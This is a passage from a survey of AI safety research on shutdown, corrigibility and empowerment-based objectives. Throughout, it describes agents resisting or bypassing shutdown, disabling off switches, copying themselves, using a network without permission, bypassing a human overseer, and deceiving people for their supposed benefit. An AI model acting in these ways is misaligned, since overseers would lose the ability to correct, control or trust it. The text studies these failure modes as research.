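This result concerns unlimited time, and most agents have no such guarantee. Inq, described in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), does have one, and it explores more often the more it expects to learn. AIXI does not, and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give a simplified example in which a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing now but might give 1 from some unknown time onwards. At the start, trying the second action once is worth 0.5875 on average, compared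 with 0.5 for never trying it. If it still gives nothing at step 100, the chance that it will ever give a reward is only 1 in 103, and the agent does better to stop trying it. The danger therefore comes from curiosity that nothing can satisfy, rather than from curiosity in general.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, who might be human. Mentee is more likely to let the mentor choose its actions when it expects to learn a lot. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and in a small simulated world it did better than both its mentor and existing agents with a stronger guarantee. But Mentee defers to the mentor in order to learn, and the probability of this falls to zero over time, so anyone who wanted to correct it later would need another method.

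### Agents from open-ended search

An agent's motives are even harder to prepare for when the process that creates it has no fixed target. Open-ended search is a family of methods that keep producing new and varied solutions, as biological evolution does. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish between what the experimenter hopes to get, what the algorithm rewards and what the resulting agents pursue.

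In ordinary training, engineers usually turn what they want directly into a reward. In open-ended search, they choose conditions that they guess will lead to what they want, which Ecoffet and colleagues compare to regulating an economy. Someone hoping to evolve intelligence, for instance, might reward only survival and reproduction, and the agents might then pursue a third thing, such as food. Small differences early on may also lead to very different agents, and these agents may have new kinds of internal structure that existing tools can't interpret.

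To measure how unpredictable this is, they suggest running a search for a while, then copying it and letting the copies continue with different random events. If the copies produced agents with different motives, a safety test on agents from one copy would reveal little about agents from another.

Evidence from biology is mixed on whether people can reshape the products of an open-ended process such as evolution. Breeders have turned wolves into dogs, and they tamed foxes in only 30 generations. But cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without solving the problem they were meant to solve. Breeders can select in every generation, which people can't easily do once animals have spread across a continent. Control over open-ended agents may similarly depend on whether people can keep selecting among them after release.

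*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that people would also have to keep updating their guidance, because a rule may stop working as the system changes. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) is more hopeful. It treats open-ended search as an aggressive form of exploration and suggests adapting existing methods for safe exploration. If Cohen and colleagues are right, any such method would have to leave some things untried.

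### Two agents with one overseer

Agents that would each defer to a person when acting alone may not do so when acting together. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) gives the example of a firm in which two AI agents each control an advertising campaign. Each agent can launch its campaign, scrap it or ask a human manager for permission. The manager knows how profitable the campaigns would be but sometimes makes mistakes, especially when little is at stake.

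Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other agent's campaign to lose 0.48, and is quite uncertain about both. If the other agent has scrapped its campaign, asking is worth 0.49 and launching is worth 0.48, so each agent asks. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the firm earns 0.4 times the first campaign's profit plus 0.6 times the second's. The table shows what each agent then expects, with the first agent's value before the second's.

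| | Second agent launches | Second agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent launches | −0.10 and 0.10 | 0.41 and 0.03 |
| First agent asks | −0.18 and 0.39 | 0.39 and 0.40 |

If both agents ask, the first can do slightly better by launching instead (0.41 rather than 0.39). The second then does better by launching too (0.10 rather than 0.03). Both end up bypassing the manager, although each would expect a better result if both asked. An agent that asks leaves the manager free to run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

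Neither agent has a motive to stay on, and both want the firm to earn as much as possible. They disagree only about which campaign is good. Agrawal and colleagues prove that agents that defer individually also defer together if the values of their actions simply add up. They also show that even a small departure from this condition can stop agents from deferring. For example, an agent that expects a value of 0.4 from its own action might stop deferring if acting together with another agent added 0.15.

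The differences in the advertising example are small because the chosen profits are very close to 0.5, the point at which an agent in this model would stop deferring even on its own. The agents also have to choose at the same time, without talking to each other. Communication might help them agree to ask or help them mislead each other. Still, the example shows that testing agents one at a time can miss a failure of control that arises only when they work together.

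### Learners that ignore interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, the operator shuts it down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, ignoring walking time, which gives the robot an incentive to stay inside. The operator wanted to protect the robot from the rain but has taught it to avoid its more important job. Some learning algorithms give an agent no such reason to avoid interruptions.

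Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's policy, rather than as part of its task. Whether the robot still learns to avoid interruptions depends on how its algorithm values an action. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, do this differently:

Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

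Suppose carrying on is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0, and the operator makes the robot stop. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, Q-learning gives the previous action a value of 9, as if the interruption hadn't happened. Sarsa gives it 0, so the robot may learn to avoid whatever led to the interruption.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that, under certain conditions, a Q-learning agent eventually behaves as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. It doesn't learn to prevent interruptions or to seek them. Sarsa can have the same property after a simple change, and so can some idealised agents that learn to act optimally in every deterministic computable world. These results count against the claim that a sufficiently capable learner must come to resist interruption.

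However, the proof for Q-learning assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes pits and permanent shutdowns. It also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which Cohen and colleagues found to be fatal in a world with irreversible dangers. Many methods for training language models learn from actions the model actually took, as Sarsa does, so they don't automatically share Q-learning's indifference. An indifferent robot also has no reason to keep its off switch working, unlike the uncertain robot in the off-switch game.

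Agrawal and colleagues mention a proposal that deals with permanent shutdown more directly, which is to build an agent that has preferences only between futures of the same length. A chess robot of this kind would prefer winning 50 games in five days to winning 40, but it wouldn't prefer 30 days of play to five, so the extra games would give it no reason to disable the switch.

### What counts as shutting down a copied model

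All these arguments assume that people know which agent they are switching off, but this is less clear when software can copy itself. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an AI assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to improve someone's internet connection and works with models from several other companies. Months later, investigators find that part of this group used a defence contractor's network without permission, but nobody can tell which part. The assistant and its copies could count as one agent or as 18.

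Shutting down such an agent could mean ending one running copy, deleting that copy's memory, or withdrawing the trained model everywhere. Cohen and colleagues have a similar difficulty defining "destroyed", because an agent might arrange for a copy to continue its work on another machine and, under some theories of personal identity, survive. They therefore don't give the word a fixed definition, and their theorem doesn't need one.

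Whether shutdown would frustrate an agent's motive depends on what the motive concerns. If one copy of a model only wants a task finished, it has little reason to resist shutdown while another copy can finish it. But if it values what it has learned in one conversation, deleting that conversation is a loss even if the same model is running on thousands of other computers. An experiment that threatens a model with "shutdown" may therefore test different motives, depending on how the model interprets the word.

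Copies also make an agent harder to shut down, even if none of them resists. If an operator tries to stop 18 copies and each attempt independently succeeds 99% of the time, there is about a 17% chance that at least one copy keeps running. An agent that wanted to avoid shutdown could make more copies of itself without tampering with the off switch. The operator would then have to find every copy to shut the agent down.

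## How emergent motives could make an agent easier to control

The tendencies that lead an agent to protect its own options could also lead it to protect a person's. An empowerment agent avoids pits because its formula counts the results the agent can bring about. If an engineer changes the formula to count the results a person can bring about, the agent gains by clearing obstacles from the person's path. Other proposals give agents drives that can be satisfied, reward them for social influence or penalise them for gaining power. A designer can also leave a motive alone and change the agent's surroundings. In most of these proposals, the designer engineers something general and hopes that useful behaviour will emerge from it.

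### Making a person's options the objective

A person in a room with a heavy door they can't open can reach two places, a desk and a window. If an assistant opens the door, they can reach eight. If they can reach each place reliably, their empowerment rises from log₂ 2 = 1 bit to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The assistant doesn't need to know where they want to go. If they are equally likely to want any of the eight places, the chance that they can get there rises from 25% to 100%. The designer gave the assistant the objective of increasing the person's empowerment but wrote no rule about doors, so its tendency to open them is emergent.

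Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed objectives of this kind as an alternative to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which require a robot not to harm people, to obey them and to protect itself. They argued that words such as "harm" are too ambiguous for a robot to apply, and suggested three measures that capture part of each law's purpose.

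| Measure | Whose actions count | Whose observations count | What it should encourage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | The person's | The person's | Protecting people |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The person's | The robot's | Responding to people |
| Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's | Self-preservation |

In one of their simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's way but can't damage the robot. A robot that maximises human empowerment stands in the beam so the person can walk past. It has a reason to do this only when the person is close enough to get through. It also avoids standing right beside the person, where it would be in the way. Salge and Polani describe a companion character in a video game that combined several of these measures. It first escaped from danger, then rescued the player and finally defended itself.

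The demonstrations are small, and Salge and Polani don't claim that the measures amount to a complete ethics. They consider the time horizon a critical limitation. A robot that looks only a few steps ahead might stop someone from falling into a pit, but it would also count an environmental law as a loss, because the law restricts what people can do now and its benefits come years later.

### From gridworlds to a coding assistant

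Calculating a person's empowerment exactly is impractical outside small environments because it means considering every sequence of actions they might take. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) estimated it by simulating random actions and measuring how much the final states varied. Their assistant clears a hallway so that the person can walk down it, whereas an assistant that had inferred the person's goal might carry them to their destination. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't outperform an assistant that knows the goal.

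Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, used a quantity that is easier to learn from experience, which they call effective empowerment:

effective empowerment = E[ Σ γᵗ I(Aₜ; S⁺) ]

Aₜ is the person's action at step t, and S⁺ is a state that follows some random number of steps later. Ordinary empowerment is calculated for the best possible way of choosing actions, but this version uses the way the person actually chooses them. An assistant using this version did better than earlier methods in a gridworld with obstacles. The method also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

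They also proved that, with a long enough horizon, maximising effective empowerment guarantees a minimum level of average reward for the person. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals cover all states evenly, and that the person and the assistant can together reach any state from the starting state. The guarantee therefore applies to the average over many possible goals, and may not hold for a person with an unusual goal.

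Effective empowerment also depends on people being somewhat unpredictable. If the person behind the door always heads for the kitchen, their action carries no information, and their effective empowerment is 0 bits whether the door is open or shut. Their ordinary empowerment would still rise from 1 bit to 3 when the door opens. An assistant that strictly maximized effective empowerment would gain nothing by opening the door for this person, even though their wishes are easy to guess.

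*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often write a long block that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. The researchers wanted the assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

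To prepare the training examples, they cut a finished program at a random point and used a language model to estimate how likely the following text was. They kept the longest continuation whose overall probability stayed above a threshold. For example, if the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.96 and 0.3, the running product is 0.95, 0.86, 0.82 and 0.25. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write three pieces and then stop. They reasoned that writing easily predicted text gives the programmer little influence over the result, so the programmer loses little by leaving it to the assistant.

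They tested the method on 554 programming problems, with another language model acting as the programmer. On average, the programmer's success rate was nearly three times as high (a 192% increase) as with an assistant fine-tuned in a more conventional way. However, the assistant had been trained on programs written by Gemma-3-27B, the same model that acted as the programmer in the main test. The method also did better than the alternatives with a different model as the programmer, which suggests that this overlap doesn't explain the whole gain.

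A study with 18 human programmers gives more direct evidence. Each used the new assistant and an untrained version of the same model whose suggestions had a length limit, without knowing which was which:

| | Empowerment assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who would prefer to use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
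| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People therefore accepted fewer suggestions from the empowerment assistant, about 17 each compared with about 21 from the other, but they preferred it. This supports the idea that people like an assistant to leave decisions to them, though they may have just liked shorter and rarer interruptions. The study also doesn't show that the assistant would accept correction in other ways. Its habit of stopping is closer to engineered than emergent, because the threshold determined exactly where each training example ended. All the tests used competitive programming problems, which differ from everyday software.

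Ellis and colleagues warn that someone could use empowerment to train an assistant to increase its own power instead of a human's. Training a helpful assistant differs from training a general power-seeker only in whose actions are counted.

### Whose options count

An assistant that increases one person's options may reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using 5×5 gridworlds that contained a user, a bystander, an assistant and some boxes. They trained assistants either to increase the user's effective empowerment or to help with whatever goal the user seemed to have. Neither objective included the bystander. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row covers 100 random layouts.

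| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to help with an inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Others left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them didn't help the user. The assistants that inferred a goal often froze the bystander, perhaps because the bystander's movements got in the user's way. An assistant trained to empower the user already expected the bystander to move at random, which may be why it gained less by freezing them.

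These percentages measure how often bystanders lost empowerment, not how much. Losses are also judged against a random assistant, which sometimes moves the box that traps the bystander, so an assistant that leaves the box alone is counted as causing a loss even though it has done nothing. Still, blocking and freezing are clear harms that nobody specified, and they emerged from an objective meant to be benevolent.

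Yang and colleagues then rewarded the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the change increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. The user reached fewer goals. The method also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which is unrealistic in a crowded building.

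A simple sum doesn't care how options are distributed. Suppose that two neighbours can each reach four places, and an assistant moves a cabinet so that one can reach eight and the other only two. The sum stays at 4 bits. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, instead combine people's power in a way that gives more weight to those who have little:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

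Here I is one person's power in bits, and a larger ξ gives more protection to the least powerful. With ξ = 1, moving the cabinet lowers P from 1 to about 0.68, so the assistant has a reason not to move it. With ξ = 3, if eight people start with 1 bit each, no gain for seven of them could make up for the eighth losing that bit.

### Options that people cannot use or do not want

More options aren't always better. Heitzig and Potham measure a person's power by how reliably they can achieve each of a wide range of possible goals:

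I = log₂ Σ C²

C is the probability that the person achieves a goal if they try, discounted for delay. The exponent can be any number above 1, but the paper argues that 2 is a natural choice. Ignoring delays, someone who can reach eight places for certain has 3 bits of power. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, they have log₂(8 × 0.5²) = 1 bit, the same as someone who can reach two places for certain.

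The formula therefore discourages an assistant from offering too many options. In the model, people make more mistakes as the number of options grows. A fairly careful person might pick what they want 60% of the time from six options, which give them about 1.1 bits of power, but only 28% of the time from twenty, which give them about 0.65. An assistant that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer all twenty, because ordinary empowerment measures the power people would have if they could make the best use of their options.

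This limits the number of options but doesn't exclude unwelcome ones. A person trying to stop gambling may want the assistant to block betting sites, even though that removes an option. The formula counts "place a bet" as a possible goal whether or not the person wants to be able to achieve it. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the assistant gradually learns which goals a person is likely to have and gives them more weight. That would make the assistant more useful, but it would again have to infer people's goals, which can involve mistakes and manipulation.

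The analysis also predicts some behaviour that should help people stay in charge. An assistant may ask for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible order, because the person might have given it by mistake. In one example, if the person presses the wrong button 10% of the time and delays matter little, the assistant does best by asking for confirmation once. The assistant also has a reason to make binding promises about how it will respond to commands, since people can plan better when they know what it will do.

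In one model, an assistant whose objective is a person's power usually lets the person pause it but disables the button that would destroy it. Suppose the person has 3 bits of power with the assistant's help and 1 bit without it. Pausing the assistant reduces the person's power by 2 bits for a short time, while destroying it reduces their power by 2 bits for as long as they would have used it. The model includes "destroy the assistant" among the person's possible goals, but losing this one option usually matters less than losing the help. Self-preservation therefore emerges even though the objective gives the assistant's survival no value in itself.

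Heitzig and Potham leave open whether this resistance is undesirable, since the assistant resists only when that increases people's power as the formula measures it. They had drawn a similar conclusion in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). But people most need an off switch when the assistant's calculations are wrong. An assistant that overestimates how much it helps will also overestimate the harm of destroying it, and if it resists for that reason, the person will no longer have the means to correct the error.

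In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues any fixed objective that scores outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe. This happens because the objective leaves out something people care about. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results. A formula for human power is also a fixed objective, so the result may apply to it.

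Heitzig and Potham partly anticipate this. They expect their formula to miss some aspects of power, so their assistant tends towards the best action but doesn't always choose it. If one action scores 3 bits and another 1 bit, a mild setting makes the assistant choose the first four times as often, while a strong setting makes it choose the first almost every time. The mild setting does less damage if the scores are wrong but makes the assistant less useful if they are right. Their proposal is theoretical, and they call for independent researchers to try to break it.

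### Drives that can be satisfied

An agent that wants as much as possible of something never has enough. A homeostatic objective has a set point, a target level beyond which more is no better. The name comes from homeostasis, the way a body keeps its temperature or blood sugar within a healthy range. Roland Pihlakas, who designs safety tests for AI agents, is one of the researchers who recommend such objectives. A simple version is

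reward = −(level − set point)²

If a repair robot's set point is ten spare parts, its reward is 0 with ten parts and −36 with either four or sixteen, so hoarding six extra parts is as bad as being six short. A robot that got one point per part would keep collecting them.

The squared penalty also helps an agent divide its attention among several needs. Engineers usually combine objectives by adding them with fixed weights, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) points out that machine-learning systems have difficulty balancing them, although every animal can. Suppose the robot is four parts short and its battery is one unit low, for a total penalty of 16 + 1 = 17. Getting one part reduces the penalty to 10, while charging the battery by one unit reduces it only to 16. The robot therefore deals with the larger shortage first and turns to the battery later. The designer chose the set points, and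 this switching between tasks emerges from them.

A set point limits how much of a resource the agent wants to hold, but it doesn't remove the incentive to control the supply. The expected penalty has two parts:

E[ (level − set point)² ] = (average level − set point)² + variance

If the robot has eight parts half the time and twelve the other half, its average is on target but its expected penalty is still 4. It could reduce this penalty by locking the storeroom so that nobody borrows parts. Bostrom's agent with exactly 32 paperclips had a similar reason to keep checking its count. Engineers could weaken the incentive by removing the penalty for any level from eight to twelve. The robot would then tolerate ordinary fluctuations, but it would still gain by preventing a rare shortage that left it with fewer than eight parts.

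A set point can make an agent's demands modest without making the agent indifferent to being switched off. Whether the robot has a reason to avoid or seek shutdown depends on how the designer scores the time afterwards. If the penalty continues while the robot is off and its stock runs down, the robot has a reason to stay on. If the scoring stops, the robot has a reason to get itself switched off whenever it expects a shortage, because the best score it can get while running is 0.

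### Rewards for influencing others

A motive to interact with others could make an agent more cooperative. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for influencing what other agents did. After each action, an agent estimated how another agent would probably have responded to a different action. The more its actual action had changed the response, the larger its reward. On average, this reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions. For example, if one agent goes left and right equally often, it has 1 bit of influence over an agent that always follows it and none over an agent that ignores it.

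The reward for influence improved cooperation in games where agents had to share resources. In one game, an influencing agent learned to move only when it was going after apples, so another agent could infer from its movement that there were apples out of view. The researchers had engineered the reward, but the signal emerged during training.

The formula measures how strong an influence is, but not whether it helps. An agent that always sends its partner to an empty tree also has 1 bit of influence, as long as the partner keeps following its signals. The partners in these games were learning to collect apples, so they had a reason to stop responding to misleading signals. As a result, influence roughly tracked usefulness. A person who can't check a chatbot's advice has less protection, and a chatbot rewarded for influence could gain as much by misleading them as by informing them.

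Salge and Polani's transfer empowerment rewards a robot when a person's actions affect what the robot observes. In one simulation, the robot shuts down whenever a person comes too close. A robot that maximises its own empowerment keeps well away from the person, because it loses all control when it shuts down. A robot that maximises the person's influence on it tends to stay near the distance at which it shuts down, so the person can stop it by taking a step. Control over the robot's position is limited, so the robot loses whatever control the person gains.

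This motive gives a robot a reason to stay within reach of its off switch, which few of the other proposals do. It also rewards the robot for responding consistently, so people can learn to direct it with gestures. But it rewards any consistent response, so a robot that always moves left when a person points right scores as well as one that follows the gesture. Designers would still have to teach the robot what people mean.

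Caring about people's power doesn't rule out manipulation either. Heitzig and Potham note that their assistant might give people false beliefs about one another when true beliefs would make it harder for those people to achieve their goals. For example, it might tell each of two suspicious neighbours that the other has already agreed to share a garden. The neighbours might benefit, but they wouldn't have agreed to be deceived. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for the gap between people's beliefs about others' behaviour and the assistant's predictions.

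### Penalising gains in power

Engineers can also leave an agent's main task unchanged and charge it for gaining power along the way. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a method for this in 2020, called attainable utility preservation. The "attainable utility" of a goal is how well the agent could achieve it if it tried. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals that it isn't supposed to pursue, and penalises any action that changes how well it could achieve them. In simplified form:

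score = task reward − λ × average |attainable utility after acting − attainable utility after doing nothing|

Suppose an operator is about to switch off a delivery robot whose two auxiliary goals are to reach the north wall and to fill its battery. The attainable utility of each goal is 0.1 if the robot does nothing and 0.9 if it disables the switch. With λ = 20, the penalty for disabling the switch is 20 × 0.8 = 16 points, more than the 10 points the robot earns for delivering a parcel. An ordinary move towards the parcel might change the attainable utilities by 0.01, for a penalty of only 0.2 points. The robot will therefore deliver parcels but leave the switch alone.

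The method uses instrumental convergence to the designer's advantage. Staying on, having energy and being able to move are useful for so many goals that a few arbitrary ones can reveal when an agent is gaining power. In gridworld tests, agents behaved cautiously and still finished their tasks even when the auxiliary goals were randomly generated. The incentive to gain power remains, though, and a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. If the parcel were worth 100 points, the robot would disable the switch, so the designer has to consider the task's value when choosing λ.

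The penalty also measures only the agent's own abilities. Yang and colleagues point out that such measures can miss a bystander's loss of influence. For example, a robot that parks in front of someone's door may still be able to do everything it could before. An agent could also try to avoid the penalty by building another machine to act for it, as Omohundro expected a chess robot to do if its designers stopped it from improving itself.

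A related idea is to alert a person to gains in power rather than penalise them. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured such gains in an agent on a shopping site's administration page, where it had to log in before it could do much. Its estimated effective empowerment rose sharply when it typed a valid username and stayed low when it typed an invalid one. A monitor based on this measure wouldn't need a list of every dangerous action. But an authorised login gives an agent the same power as a stolen password, so someone would still have to decide which gains were legitimate.

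### Changing the surroundings

An emergent motive depends partly on the agent's surroundings, so people can sometimes redirect it without changing the reward. For example, fresh batteries would end the dust-collecting vacuum's trips to its charger. In Salge and Polani's simulation, the robot kept away from people because of the shutdown zone around them. When it had a better model of where a person would walk, it could stay nearby and keep more of its empowerment. A robot might therefore be less likely to avoid a person who moves predictably.

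Salge and Polani also describe a game in which the player's arrows could kill a companion character. The companion assumed that the player was equally likely to take any action, so it avoided standing where an arrow could hit it. When researchers had it assume that the player would never deliberately destroy it, it fled less often, even though its surroundings hadn't changed. The assumption worked because the player was friendly. A robot that assumed the same about a careless driver would be easier to approach but more likely to be run over.

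Describing a shutdown as routine or assigning an unrelated task greatly reduced sabotage by language-model agents. Such changes take little effort and don't require retraining the model. They may not work on agents with frozen policies or on planners that can find another route. If the change is only in wording, it works only if the agent believes what it is told.

The occupancy robot shows how much belief can matter. It only just prefers accepting a one-move pause (18.2 bits) to preventing it (18 bits). If there is a probability q that the operator will never switch it back on, accepting is worth

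(1 − q) × 18.2 + q × 2 = 18.2 − 16.2q

This falls below 18 once q exceeds about 1.2%, so a robot would start blocking the switch if it knew that operators failed to restart such robots after more than about one in 80 pauses.

Putting the off switch out of the agent's reach works for a wider range of motives, because it doesn't depend on what the agent wants or believes. But it works only if the agent can't find another way to avoid shutdown, such as persuading the operator or copying itself to another machine. Changes made during training, such as moving the coin in some of CoinRun's levels, may last longer than changes made afterwards, but only if engineers know which features of the environment to vary.
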